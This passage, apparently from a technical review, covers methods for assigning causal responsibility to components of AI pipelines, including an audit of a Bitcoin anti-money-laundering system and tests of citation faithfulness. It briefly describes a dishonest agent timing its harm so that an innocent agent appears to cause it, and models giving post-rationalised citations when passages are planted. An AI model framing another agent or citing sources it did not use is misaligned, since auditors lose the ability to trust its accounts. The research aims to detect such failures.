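| **Credit** | **model 1/2, rule 1/2, officer 0** | **model 1/6, rule 1/6, officer 2/3** |

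The officer did the same thing in both columns. Her credit rises from nothing to two-thirds only because the columns make different assumptions about what would have happened without her. A claim that she earned two-thirds of the credit is therefore incomplete unless the bank also states that assumption, the null policy.

Assumptions about the checks matter just as much. Some systems treat a check that fails to answer as a reason for caution. If the credit model's null policy were "fail" and declines passed through without an officer, A would be refused whatever the auditor switched off, and every component would get a credit of 0. Chaughule and colleagues fix their null policies before computing any credit and report how much the results depend on them, which makes it harder to choose an assumption for the answer it gives.

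Mahale rejects removal altogether, arguing that taking out a step puts the system in a condition it never normally meets. The alternative is resampling, in which the auditor has the component decide again and checks whether the outcome changes. That works for a language model, which may give a different answer the second time. But the bankruptcy rule always gives the same answer, so resampling would assign it zero effect even on applicant C, whom it alone refused. Mahale acknowledges the problem and asks auditors to report, next to each effect, how often resampling changed the component's output. If the output never changed, an effect of zero shows only that resampling didn't measure the component's effect, so resampling can't replace null policies in a pipeline that mixes rules with language models.

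Shapley credit also takes a lot of computation. Three components have 8 combinations of on and off, and 20 have more than a million. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026), a debugging tool for language-model agents, tries components in a random sample of orders instead of every possible order. Shah tested it on an artificial failure that occurred only if two particular steps both went wrong. The tool gave those steps credits of 0.44 and 0.45, and gave a third, irrelevant step about 0. The total was 0.909, and the exact answer was 0.91. Testing one step at a time counted the same failure twice, giving each faulty step full credit because correcting either one alone prevented the failure.

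The average also covers combinations that never occurred, so a component can get credit for what it would have done with another component off, even if it did nothing in the actual case. This happened in the money-laundering pipeline that Chaughule and colleagues audited. Shapley credit suits questions about how a system works in general, but actual causation is the better fit for explaining one applicant's refusal.

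### Results that follow from the design alone

Some attributions require no experiment. If either of two components can trigger an outcome but one never did in the cases studied, the other gets all the credit. Chaughule and colleagues prove this and similar statements before reporting any measurements, so that nobody mistakes what follows from a system's design for an experimental finding.

The bank could easily make that mistake. Suppose again that no decline goes out without the officer, and that she confirms every one. For applicant B, the model and the officer are both necessary for the decline, so each gets 1/2. For applicant A, the officer gets 2/3. A bank with equal numbers of refusals like A's and B's could report that its officers earned 58% of the credit for declines. Anyone could calculate that figure from the flowchart, and it would be the same if the officers never read the files,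 so it isn't evidence of human oversight, although it sounds like it.

Attribution requires evidence when the system's design doesn't determine which component changed the outcome. Chaughule and colleagues list four conditions under which this happens: components behave randomly, a component can push decisions in either direction, components interact, or a signal reaches the decision by more than one route. For example, if the officers sent some files back, their credit for the outcome would depend on how often they did so and for whom, so the bank would have to count those cases.

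### A signal with two routes to the decision

Suppose the bank replaces its bankruptcy rule with a language model that reads the whole file, including the credit score, and recommends a loan or a refusal. A high score can then lead to a refusal either directly, by crossing the 0.70 cut-off, or indirectly, by influencing the language model's recommendation. If the two checks agree, the model's recommendation may reflect the whole file or only the score.

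To separate the routes, an auditor can feed the cut-off one score and the language model another. Let *s* be a low score, *s*′ a high one, and *Y*(*a*, *b*) the probability of refusal when the cut-off receives *a* and the language model reads *b*. Chaughule and colleagues use the standard definitions from statistics:

- The direct effect is *Y*(*s*′, *s*) − *Y*(*s*, *s*), in which only the cut-off sees the high score.
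- The mediated effect is *Y*(*s*, *s*′) − *Y*(*s*, *s*), in which only the language model sees it.
- The total effect is *Y*(*s*′, *s*′) − *Y*(*s*, *s*), in which both see it.

An auditor who has the pipeline can run the mixed cases directly, whereas researchers who can only observe people have to estimate the results from assumptions, because nobody has two values of the same trait at once.

The direct and mediated effects need not add up to the total. Mahale defines the mediated effect differently, as whatever remains after subtracting the direct effect from the total. Imagine a language model that always copies the score, in two versions of the bank:

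| Design | Direct | Mediated, as Chaughule and colleagues define it | Mediated, as Mahale defines it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| either check can refuse | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| both checks must agree to refuse | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The definitions give opposite answers in both designs. Each is a defensible meaning of "mediated effect", so a regulator can learn very little from the statement "the language model's mediated effect was zero" without the formula.

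Percentages can mislead further when the routes oppose each other. A retrieved document might support approving a loan while prompting a later check to raise a flag. Mahale works through an artificial case with a total effect of +0.30, a direct effect of −0.10 and a mediated effect of +0.40, which makes the mediated "share" 133%. Mahale had committed in advance to ranking components by this share, and found the flaw before collecting any data. Statisticians had known of it since the 1990s. Mahale's specification for records therefore includes the direction of every effect and a count of the cases where a ratio made no sense.

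### Components that behave randomly

A language model's step is harder to test by resampling than a rule is, because the outcome can change for reasons unrelated to that step. When the step gives a new answer, the steps after it run again and may give new answers of their own.

Mahale's artificial example, mentioned earlier, shows how bad this can get. It is a chain of four steps, each returning 0 or 1. Step 0 is a coin flip that nothing else reads. Step 1 stands for a retrieval and is also a coin flip. Step 2 is another unused coin flip. Step 3 stands for a tool call, which copies the retrieval's result with probability *q* = 0.9 and otherwise does the opposite. The outcome is

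*y* = *w* × (step 1) + (1 − *w*) × (step 3), with *w* = 0.5.

In the run that Mahale analyses, the retrieval and the tool call both returned 1, so *y* = 1. A step's effect is the average outcome after resampling that step, minus 1.

| Step | Role | Effect with fresh randomness | Effect with shared randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unused | −0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | retrieval, decisive | −0.50 | −0.50 |
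| 2 | unused | −0.05 | 0 |
| 3 | tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 |

With fresh randomness, resampling step 0 also repeats the retrieval's coin flip. The average outcome falls to 0.5, as it does when the auditor resamples the retrieval itself. Step 0, which has no influence, and the retrieval, which decided the case, therefore both score −0.50. Mahale proves that they tie on every run of this chain, so more reruns won't distinguish them.

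With shared randomness, the later steps reuse the random numbers from the original run. Resampling step 0 then changes none of them, so its effect is 0. The retrieval's effect is still −0.50.

This is a large improvement, but it can miss the retrieval's effect. On about one run in ten (9.74% of 20,000 simulated runs), the tool call does the opposite of what the retrieval returned. When the auditor reuses that run's random number, the tool call again does the opposite of whatever the new retrieval returns. One of the two is always 1 and the other 0, so the outcome stays at 0.5 and the retrieval scores exactly zero. If the auditor instead holds the tool call fixed and changes only the retrieval, the outcome does change, with a direct effect of 0.25 in size.

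The cancellation is exact only because the two routes have equal weight. Mahale found no exact zeros at five other values of *w*. The weights in real pipelines will seldom be exactly equal, but partial cancellation could still shrink an effect until it looks negligible. A zero doesn't prove that a step was unused, although unused steps always score zero and a supplier wanting to clear its component would be tempted to treat a zero as proof.

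Shah handles the same problem by keeping the fresh randomness and selecting the latest step whose effect is still distinguishable from zero. Shah calls this step the point of commitment, the last moment when a different decision could have prevented the run from failing. Mahale applied both methods to 60 runs of the four-step chain. Shah's rule selected the tool call in every run. Under shared randomness, the retrieval had the largest effect in 52 runs, so the two methods agreed in only 8.

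Mahale doesn't count this as an error in either method. One finds where the outcome became inevitable, and the other finds which component's action made the difference. The eight agreements are less reassuring than they look, because on this chain the methods can agree only when the cancellation has masked the retrieval's effect and left the tool call with the larger one. The disagreement also depends on the tool call's 10% chance of departing from the retrieval. If it always copied the retrieval, resampling it would change nothing, and Shah's rule would also select the retrieval. A bank that reports "the step that caused the refusal" should therefore state which method it used.

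### Making a rerun match the original

Before changing anything, an auditor should rerun the original case and check that the outcome is the same. Language models often fail this check because of the batch-size effect that Thinking Machines Lab measured. According to Willison (2025), the lab also found the problem in services running on ordinary processors, not only those on graphics processors.

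Mahale recommends using the software that removes this effect, with the same processor model and software versions as the original run. The auditor should then measure how much reruns still differ when nothing has been changed, and report no effect smaller than that. Shah found that a model on a local machine replays exactly when it handles one request at a time with a fixed seed. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, go further than Mahale and require an otherwise idle server running one replay at a time. They say that handling several requests together can prevent an exact match even with the special software, whereas Mahale thinks the software makes it unnecessary to run replays one at a time. An auditor can test the actual server instead of relying on either view.

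The rest of the system has to match as well. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved snapshots of a test environment for AI agents at 24 points. The environment's tools failed at random, either 5% or 20% of the time. They restored each snapshot five times with the same seed and let a fixed program, with no language model, continue from there. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points with the 5% failure rate and at 20 of the 24 with the 20% rate.

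The snapshots had left out the system's position in its random number sequence. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored that position, all 24 matched. Comparing the copies only with each other would have missed the fault, and so would checking only the final score, which never changed. They want anyone who attributes a failure to publish a measured rate of agreement between the restored run and the original. They found no such rate reported for any of the rerun-based methods they reviewed, including Shah's.

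Sharing random numbers between the original and changed cases also works less well once their text differs. A language model's software can pick a word by laying out all the possible words along a line, each with a length equal to its probability, and seeing where a random number lands. If an early word becomes slightly more likely, every later word shifts along the line, and the same random number may land on a different word. Mahale simulated pairs of word distributions that differed by 18% of their probability. Reusing the random number produced the same word 63% of the time at best and 0.4% at worst, when the vocabulary had 100,000 words. A method that takes both sets of probabilities into account produced the same word 82% of the time in every case, so Mahale wants systems to store those probabilities even though they take up space. The simulations used artificial distributions, so the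 exact rates for a real model remain unknown.

### Omissions and duties

An outcome can also depend on an omission, such as a supervisor failing to stop a machine. Du and Chen's Audita, an auditing system for groups of AI agents and robots, treats omissions as possible causes. If someone had a duty to act, the missing action becomes a variable that the auditor can switch.

Suppose the bank required its officer to return any file in which a natural disaster had led to the bankruptcy, and A's was such a file. The officer's failure to return it would be a but-for cause with a degree of 1, while the credit model and the rule would each keep a degree of 1/2. An ordinary list of what each component did would omit the officer's failure.

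Audita works in stages:

1. It discards any command whose effect never reached the outcome, which deals with cases like Billy's rock.
2. It grades the remaining causes under Halpern's 2015 definition. The grade is 1 divided by the number of elements in the joint cause plus the number of other facts held fixed. For A's two checks this is 1/2.
3. It reruns the case without each proposed cause and drops any whose removal doesn't make the harm less likely.
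4. It checks separately whether each party broke a duty, and finds a party culpable only if it both broke a duty and helped cause the outcome.

Du and Chen show why it would be unsafe to assign blame based on causation alone. A dishonest agent can choose to do harm only after a particular innocent agent sends a message, which makes the innocent agent a but-for cause of the harm. In 600 simulated incidents using this trick or a related one, the innocent agent's causal involvement reached the maximum every time, but Audita never found it culpable. Someone might have a reason to try this in a pipeline with components from rival suppliers.

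Audita was tested on a team of language models solving school mathematics problems, with deliberately introduced faults, and on constructed robot accidents modelled on public records. The error is the total gap between the reported degrees of responsibility and the true ones, so lower is better.

| Method | Mathematics team | Accidents with two sufficient causes | Accidents from an omission |
|---|---|---|---|
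| Audita, full version | 0.170 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| Shapley credit | 0.223 | 0.833 | 0.667 |
| changing one step at a time | 0.408 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| a language model reading the log | 0.589 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

A version without access to the correct answers to the mathematics problems did slightly better on them, at 0.159. Changing one step at a time did worst on the accidents with two sufficient causes, which have the same structure as applicant A's refusal. Audita assigned no blame in 300 accidents that were nobody's fault.

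Du and Chen computed the true degrees of responsibility from the same kind of definitions that Audita applies, so its perfect scores show that the program carries out its definition correctly. They can't show that a court, or applicant A, would accept that definition. Much of Audita's advantage also comes from the duties. Without them, it did no better on the mathematics team than changing one step at a time. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts fixed and varied only the standard of duty, the finding of culpability flipped in 69.8% of cases. An Audita verdict therefore depends on the standard of duty, just as a Shapley credit depends on the null policy.

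Shapley credit was more accurate than Audita with the smallest of three language models on the mathematics team, at 0.041 against 0.111. Audita also lost its advantage on 184 existing logs that nobody could rerun. A cut-down version named the right agent 40.8% of the time, compared with 41.3% to 51.1% for language models reading the same logs. Computing time is no obstacle for a bank with five components, since an exact search takes just under a second for eight possible causes and about a minute for fourteen.

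### Statistics from disturbed inputs

*SETA* (Chowdhury and D'Souza, 2026) takes a statistical approach, without replacing any component's output. It disturbs the system's input, for instance by adding artificial fog to a photograph, and reruns the whole pipeline. Each component has properties that should still hold after the disturbance. For example, an object detector should find only objects it found before. A component's failure-contribution score is the proportion of failed runs in which it violated its own properties. Dividing each score by the total is then supposed to give each component's share.

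The main example is a vision system for railway maintenance vehicles, with one object detector and five classifiers that read signs and signals. Under artificial fog, the detector scored 0.45, the speed-sign classifier 0.30 and the main-signal classifier 0.10. The other three classifiers never ran. The published scores don't add up to 1 for any disturbance, including fog, so they are safer to read as a ranking than as shares of the total.

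A second test used three image classifiers working side by side. SETA estimated each one's accuracy to within two percentage points and ranked a small custom network as the weakest, but the measured accuracy of a network called VGG16 was 0.16 points lower. Neither test included a known fault, planted to check whether SETA would find it.

SETA also counts a run as failed whenever any component breaks one of its properties, even if the final result stays the same. Suppose an auditor varied applicant A's income slightly, and her score moved back and forth across 0.70. The bank would still refuse her every time because of her bankruptcy, but SETA would record repeated failures and attribute them to the credit model. The bank could learn from this that the model is unstable near the cut-off and needs testing, but not why it refused her. Chowdhury and D'Souza describe SETA's scores as correlational,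 not causal.

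## An audit that separated the deciding rule from the explaining model

Chaughule and colleagues applied the but-for test, actual causation, Shapley credit and the split between direct and mediated effects to one pipeline that looks for money laundering in Bitcoin transactions. For each case, a language model writes a justification that quotes financial regulations. A one-line rule made most of the decisions, but a reader would naturally assume that the language model had made them.

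### The pipeline and its 120 cases

A transaction passes through six parts:

1. A detector gives the transaction a risk score from 0 to 1, and a second model scores the wallets (Bitcoin addresses) linked to it.
2. An investigator, which is a language model with a limited number of tool calls, gathers evidence about the transaction and its neighbours. It can see the scores.
3. A compliance agent searches six regulatory documents for clauses that might apply. The software removes any citation that doesn't match the retrieved text.
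4. A judge, also a language model, reads the evidence, the clauses and the transaction's score, and gives a verdict.
5. A gate checks whether the cited clauses support the judge's flag, and downgrades the flag if they don't.
6. An override flags the case if any linked wallet scores 0.90 or more, whatever the judge concluded.

A flagged case becomes a suspicious activity report only if the transaction's own score is at least 0.70. The designers based the override on Recommendation 20 of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering. FATF (2012) recommends that the law require a report when an institution "suspects or has reasonable grounds to suspect" that funds come from crime. The recommendation sets no score, so the designers chose the figure of 0.90 themselves.

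The cases come from Elliptic++, a public dataset. Elmougy and Liu (2023) built it by adding 822,942 wallets to an existing set of 203,769 transactions, as they describe in *Demystifying Fraudulent Transactions and Illicit Nodes in the Bitcoin Network*. Chaughule and colleagues used 80 lawful transactions as controls, half with detector scores above 0.5 and half below. The other 40 transactions were harder cases with links to illicit wallets, but only 8 of them were illicit. Elmougy and Liu label a wallet illicit if it took part in at least one illicit transaction, so a lawful payment can come under suspicion because its wallet was involved in a different transaction that was illicit.

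### Credit for a flag

The table gives each component's Shapley credit for the event "flagged", using the null policies described earlier. The figures are rounded.

| Cases | Override | Judge | Gate | Probability of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all 120 | +0.554 | +0.119 | −0.087 | 0.587 |
| 80 lawful controls | +0.444 | +0.179 | −0.130 | 0.493 |
| 40 harder cases | +0.775 | 0 | 0 | 0.775 |

The override received about 94% of the credit, the judge about 20%, and the gate about −15%. The gate's share is negative because it cancelled most of what the judge flagged, so the 6% left after the override's share doesn't measure how many flags the judge was responsible for. All the judge's credit came from lawful transactions, where every flag is a false alarm, and it flagged none of the 40 harder cases.

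The override was hardly better at telling illicit transactions from lawful ones. The pipeline's rates work out to about 70 flagged transactions out of 120, and only 4 of those were illicit. The sample contained just 8 illicit transactions, too few to estimate how often a flag would be right in practice. Chaughule and colleagues therefore built another set from later transactions with no close links to the wallets used in training. In that set, the pipeline flagged 12 of 26 illicit transactions and 18 of 48 lawful ones, and all 30 flags came from the override. An illicit transaction was 1.23 times as likely to be flagged as a lawful one, with a 95% interval of 0.71 to 2.14, so the pipeline may not have been separating them at all.

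The wallet scores the override uses are weak evidence. In *Revisiting Elliptic++ for Bitcoin Forensics*, Liang, Trimborn and van Giersbergen (2026) re-examined a standard wallet classifier using its F1 score, which combines the share of illicit wallets it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The score fell from 0.846 to 0.291 when they tested the classifier only on wallets that appeared after its training period. The audited pipeline's wallet model, also tested on later data, scored 0.28.

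Scoring wallets also selects different cases for review than scoring transactions does. Malik (2026), in *Do Transaction-Level and Actor-Level AML Queues Agree?*, scored the same Bitcoin data both ways and made a review list of the riskiest 1% of wallets under each method. On average, only 37% of the wallets on at least one list were on both. Some disagreement between the wallet rule and the transaction labels was therefore to be expected.

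Because the override makes the decision, an engineer would change little by rewriting the judge's prompt but could help a great deal by improving the rule. Chaughule and colleagues tried a simple statistical model that combined ten features of the network around a transaction. On a larger set of later cases, it was 3.19 times as likely to flag an illicit transaction as a lawful one, compared with 1.80 times for the single-wallet rule. They call this a proof of concept because they had only 56 illicit cases to train it on.

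They also examined single cases, using 160 traces stored from their first runs. The override was a but-for cause in all 70 traces that ended in a flag, and the judge was a but-for cause in at most 6. Some of these figures are ranges because the pipeline stored the gate's result only when the gate fired. Where that result was missing, they calculated responsibility for every result consistent with the record.

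### A prompt cut short

In those first runs, the judge had seemed to do almost nothing because of a configuration fault. A language model's context length is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once. Nobody had set it for the judge, so the server set it automatically and silently dropped whatever didn't fit.

The pipeline ran on Ollama, a program that runs language models on the user's own computer. According to Ollama's *Context length*, the default context length is about 4,000 tokens on a graphics card with less than 24 gigabytes of memory, 32,000 on a card with a medium amount of memory, and 256,000 on one with a large amount. The same pipeline can therefore give its judge the whole prompt on one machine and only part of it on another.

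Chaughule and colleagues reran the 120 cases at two settings. With 32,000 tokens the judge returned a verdict every time, but with 4,000 it returned none in 70% of cases. Adding up the credits at the shorter setting still gives a flag rate of 58.0%, against 58.7% with the full prompt, so an operator who watched only the flag rate would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

The credits changed more. With the short prompt, the judge's credit was indistinguishable from zero and the gate's rose from −0.087 to +0.095, so the gate appeared to add flags instead of reducing them. An attribution can therefore be correct for the runs it describes and still mislead people about the system the designers thought they had built.

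The override had also looked responsible for everything in the first runs. Chaughule and colleagues don't count that as a finding, because the design guarantees that result when the judge raises no flags.

A similar fault appeared when they moved to a second dataset. A network proxy intercepted the calls to the language model, and the first run produced no verdicts. Counting the missing verdicts would have exposed both faults.

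### Evidence or score

With the full prompt restored, the judge did flag transactions. To find out whether it was using the evidence or repeating the detector's score, Chaughule and colleagues tested it alone on 76 sets of evidence. They showed it each set with a score of 0.10 and again with 0.90, changing nothing else.

Of the 76 sets, 24 tested an invented policy with known answers. Another 28 described recognisable laundering schemes in plain terms, in matched pairs where one case broke the rules and the other complied. The last 24 were real Bitcoin transactions, which are much harder to read because the dataset hides what most of its features mean, with entries such as "LF_1: −0.155".

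The prompt's wording also mattered. The pipeline's own prompt included an instruction to match the verdict to a risk tier based on the score, so a judge that copied the score was partly following instructions. A neutral version described the score as an uncertain estimate. The table shows how many percentage points the flag rate rose when the score went from 0.10 to 0.90.

| Model | Laundering schemes, pipeline's prompt | Laundering schemes, neutral prompt | Bitcoin, pipeline's prompt | Bitcoin, neutral prompt |
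|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the pipeline's judge) | 96 | 48 | 100 | 57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15 | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86 | 9 | 100 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 42 | 10 | 100 | 0 |

On the Bitcoin transactions, all four models followed the score every time under the pipeline's prompt. Qwen2.5 14B never flagged anything with the neutral prompt, so its zero isn't a sign of independence. On the readable cases, a larger model or a neutral prompt reduced the effect considerably.

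The pipeline's judge relied on the detector's score even when it could read the rest of the evidence. Relying on the score is reasonable when the other evidence is a list of unlabelled numbers, since the detector was fairly good. In some trials with readable evidence, the researchers gave a low score to a case that clearly broke the rules, or a high score to a compliant one. The pipeline's judge followed the wrong score in 96% of these calls, Qwen2.5 14B in 42% and Llama 3.1 70B in 16%. Chaughule and colleagues wrote the cases, and several of the violations paraphrase the clause they break, so the test measures whether a model will use obvious evidence, not how well it reasons about law.

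The judge's copying had little effect on the full pipeline's flags. When the researchers varied the score shown to the judge on all 120 cases, Llama 8B flagged none of them at 0.1 or 0.3, 15% at 0.5, and all of them at 0.7 and 0.9. But the pipeline's final flag rate moved by less than 4 percentage points, because the gate rejected almost all the judge's flags and the override decided the rest.

The score did have a large direct effect on which cases became suspicious activity reports. This effect came from the fixed cut-off of 0.70 and didn't depend on the judge's verdict. An auditor asking only whether the score matters would get different answers for flags and for reports.

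### Genuine quotations from the wrong clauses

The pipeline's citation check worked as intended. It removed at least one unsupported citation from 37 of the 160 stored assessments, and all 202 citations that remained across the set matched the retrieved text.

To see whether the clauses affected the verdict, Chaughule and colleagues hid the score and kept the facts of each laundering case, but replaced its clauses with ones about a different kind of scheme. The pipeline's judge had flagged every case that broke the rules when given the right clauses, and it still flagged 90% with the wrong ones. Llama 70B flagged at least 97%. Only Qwen2.5 14B with the neutral prompt responded strongly to the change, with its flagging rate falling from 99% to 41%.

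Many of these flags quoted an inapplicable clause word for word as their basis: 50 of 123 for Llama 8B, 103 of 138 for Llama 70B and 87 of 98 for Qwen2.5 14B. Every quotation passed the citation check, which tests only whether the words occur in the source.

A flag on one of these cases could still be correct, since the facts did show a violation. But the stated legal reason was wrong, and an analyst who looked up the quotation would find it at the cited location.

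The justification can therefore fail because the clause it cites does not apply or because the model that wrote it did not decide the case. Chaughule and colleagues conclude that nobody should treat a language model's justification as evidence of which component flagged a transaction. This pipeline would have scored well in an evaluation of explanation quality alone.

### Hiding the score

As a remedy, Chaughule and colleagues tested a "blind-first" version of the pipeline that removed every score from the judge's prompt and ran the wallet rule separately. If the judge and the rule disagreed, the case went to a person.

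Changing the hidden score altered none of 600 replies, so the judge had no direct access to it. But Llama 8B now flagged every case. Without the score, it apparently had no way to tell lawful cases from unlawful ones.

Qwen2.5 14B had no access to the detector scores, but it flagged lawful transactions with high scores 72% of the time and those with low scores 37% of the time. This gap made it look more promising at first, even though both groups were lawful.

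The likely explanation is that the score had already influenced the evidence, since the investigator could see it while deciding what to look up. The researchers trained a classifier to predict a case's score band from the shape of its evidence file alone, using features such as the number of wallet lookups, the number of tool errors and whether the investigator had run out of steps. Its AUC was 0.80, meaning that, given one case from each band, it would rank them correctly about 80% of the time. With shuffled labels, the AUC was 0.49, about the same as guessing.

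This shows that information about the score survived in the file, but it doesn't prove that Qwen used that information. Some of the difference may come from the features of the transactions that led the detector to score them differently. The audit also reused evidence from an investigator that had seen the scores, so all its credits depend on that evidence. A cleaner test would also hide the score from the investigator and gather the evidence again.

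The blind version also had a practical drawback, which was that it sent more lawful controls to a person. The proportion rose from about half in the original design to 100% with Llama, and from 57% to 73% with Qwen. But all 8 illicit transactions reached a person under both models, compared with less than half the time in the original design.

### A rule that would have acted second

Actual causation and Shapley credit can give different results for the same case, as a variant of the override shows. In this variant, the wallet rule still raises a flag when a linked wallet scores 0.90 or more, but it also clears a flag that has passed the gate if every linked wallet scores below 0.50. Chaughule and colleagues calculated the variant's effects from stored outputs and never ran it as a live system.

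Suppose the judge raises a flag, the gate rejects it, and the wallets all have low scores. The new rule would also have cleared the flag, but the gate had already rejected it. The table shows how switching on each component changes the probability of a flag, for every order in which the components can be switched on.

| Order of switching on | Judge | Gate | Wallet rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| judge, gate, wallet rule | +1 | −1 | 0 |
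| judge, wallet rule, gate | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| each of the other four orders | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Credit** | **+1/3** | **−1/6** | **−1/6** |

The wallet rule did nothing in the actual case, but it gets a credit of −1/6 because it would have cleared the case with the gate off. Chaughule and colleagues found this in eight combinations of case and model. The rule changed the actual outcome in only one case, where it lowered the probability of a flag from 0.20 to 0.

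Under actual causation, the wallet rule has no responsibility in those eight combinations. It is like Billy, whose rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy's hadn't. The gate's responsibility drops from 1 to 1/2 because the flag would not have survived even without the gate.

Both answers are correct. Someone who has to explain why this transaction wasn't flagged should name the gate. An engineer deciding whether it is safe to remove the gate needs the Shapley result, which shows that the wallet rule would catch these flags. A report that gives only one number and calls it "responsibility" will mislead one of these readers.

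### Two published systems

Chaughule and colleagues also ran smaller checks on two systems built by other researchers. In both, a language model's output again had little effect on the decision.

*OCR-APT* (Aly, Mansour and Youssef, 2025) describes a system that searches computer logs for cyberattacks. A graph model picks out suspicious clusters of activity, and a language model writes an attack report about each. Chaughule and colleagues gave the language model all 26 candidate clusters from one dataset, including 18 harmless ones, and it reported every one as an attack. The prompt's description of the material as detection alerts could have caused this result, so they removed that wording and asked directly whether each cluster was malicious or benign. The language model again called all 26 malicious, which showed that the graph model was doing all the selecting.

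The audit used a small Llama model, whereas Aly and colleagues mainly used GPT-4o-mini. But they had also tested a small Llama model and found that it recovered much the same attack stages. In their results, the language model was more useful than the audit might suggest. On one computer, while analyzing the surrounding activity, it identified a malicious program that the graph model had missed. It contributed to the content of the report even though it couldn't identify which clusters warranted one.

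Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) use a language model in *RiskTagger* to grade cryptocurrency addresses as high, medium, low or no suspicion of laundering. They report that its grades matched those of human experts in 84.1% of a sample from the 2025 theft from the Bybit exchange. However, the released code gives high, medium and low suspicion the same final label, 1. It drops addresses graded "no suspicion" without labelling them, and assigns the label 0 only through a fixed rule that skips certain addresses.

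Chaughule and colleagues tested 20 addresses linked to the theft and 20 that they presumed harmless. Adding false high-risk tags to the input changed the grade for 21 of the 40. Rerunning the model on identical input also changed 21 grades, so the tags had no effect distinguishable from the model's randomness. The final label changed for at most one address in each group. This check used a small Llama model, while Lin and colleagues used the much larger Qwen3-Max, which may give steadier grades, but those grades would still pass through the same mapping rule.

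In the design Lin and colleagues describe, the system follows the money onward only from addresses graded high. The model therefore helps determine which addresses the system examines next, even where it has little influence on their labels.

### Other pipelines

The in-depth results cover one pipeline, and the whole-pipeline comparisons used only Llama 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, both far smaller than the leading models of 2026. A stronger judge might use readable evidence better, as Llama 70B did, but the override could still flag a case without input from the judge.

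The second dataset, a simulation of bank transfers with planted laundering, showed a similar pattern. The pipeline flagged 7 of 20 difficult laundering cases, 6 of them through the override. On its own, the judge flagged 13 of 40 lawful transfers with high scores and none of 40 with low scores. But the researchers had no wallet model for this dataset and built a substitute from the detector's other scores, so this was more a second test of the same design than an independent test.

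The pattern also appears outside finance. *Self-Evolving Agentic Workflows via Semantic Decomposition of Complex Tasks* (2026) describes a game-playing agent whose decision modules were mostly ordinary code. Its language-model judge rarely decided anything during play. It disagreed with the code only once and had almost disappeared by the later rounds.

This separation is not a general rule, however. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) examined 40 systems built around language models and found that 48% of the models' outputs affected what the program did next or ran as code. At least one output did so in 36 of the systems. A system's purpose is a poor guide to which part of it decides, because the share varied widely even among systems built for the same purpose, from 0% to 100% for software-engineering agents.

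Even in anti-money-laundering work, some designs leave the recommendation to the language model. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026) propose a system in which the model recommends whether to dismiss, monitor or escalate an alert. They test the recommendation by changing a fact, such as removing a link to a high-risk counterparty, and checking whether the recommendation and its stated reasons change to match. The system scored 0.76 out of 1 on this test, using simulated data. If a fixed rule could escalate an alert on its own, as the wallet override does, the test would need to cover the final decision as well as the model's recommendation.

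## Retrieved documents or the model's own memory

A language model that answers with retrieved documents in its prompt can take a statement from those documents or from its own memory, meaning the information that training left in its weights. At the invented bank, the source affects whether applicant C's refusal letter is right about the bank's policy, and whether the statement really came from the clause the letter cites. It doesn't affect whether C gets a loan, because the bankruptcy rule has already settled that.

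### How an answer gets its citations

Engineers call the usual arrangement retrieval-augmented generation. A retriever finds perhaps five passages, and the software numbers them and puts them in the prompt with the question and an instruction to cite. The model then writes its answer one token at a time, generating citations the same way as the words around them, so nothing in the software ensures that a citation's number matches the passage the statement came from. Other systems write the answer first and then search for a source that matches it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) point out in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that a citation added this way can't reflect how the model reached its answer.

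Suppose the letter tells C that a new application is possible twelve months after the bankruptcy ends, and cites a clause of the lending policy that says exactly that. The same letter could have come about in three ways:

- The model took the twelve months from the clause.
- The model would probably have written "twelve months" anyway, and the clause made it more likely.
- The model wrote "twelve months" from memory, then cited the clause because it matched.

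If C looks up the clause, it will support the letter in every case. But if the bank changes the period to twenty-four months, only a model that relies on the clause will reliably change its letters too. If the model relies on memory, its letters may still promise twelve months while citing a clause that now specifies twenty-four.

Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. In the third case the citation is correct but unfaithful, which they call post-rationalised. The second case is harder to classify, because the clause had some effect but the letter would probably have read the same without it. A source can also have an effect without providing support. Wang and colleagues note that a false item in an agent's stored memory can cause an action while supporting nothing.

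### Where the figure of 57% comes from

The claim that up to 57% of citations are post-rationalised comes from the same paper by Wallat and colleagues. They tested one model, Command R+, on real users' questions that Wikipedia can answer. Cohere trained this model to answer from documents.

1. The model answered each question from five passages, with citations.
2. The researchers took a short cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different passage.
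3. The model answered again, and they checked whether it now cited the doctored passage for that phrase.

When the researchers picked the doctored passage at random, the model cited it in 12% of cases. The model cited it in 57% of cases when it was relevant but the first answer hadn't cited it, and in 55% when the first answer had cited it for something else. These percentages cover only the cases where the phrase reappeared in the second answer, about two-thirds of the total.

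So the 57% figure is how often a deliberate attempt to mislead one model worked in the most effective of three versions, not how often ordinary citations are unfaithful. It also doesn't show that the answers came from memory, since the model could have read the answer in the right passage and then cited the wrong one.

### What later tests found

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about him. When they added four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the summary instead.

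When the doctored passage was relevant but uncited, this happened for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 2.9% on a set of web texts. Khan and Bhuyan also ran a control in which they planted nothing. The control mattered most for passages that the first answer had already cited for another sentence. The model cited all of these when nothing was planted, because the researchers had selected passages it already cited, so the 79% to 90% it cited after planting is not evidence that planting caused the citations. When the researchers counted only citations attached to the planted claim, the rate was 11% to 20%.

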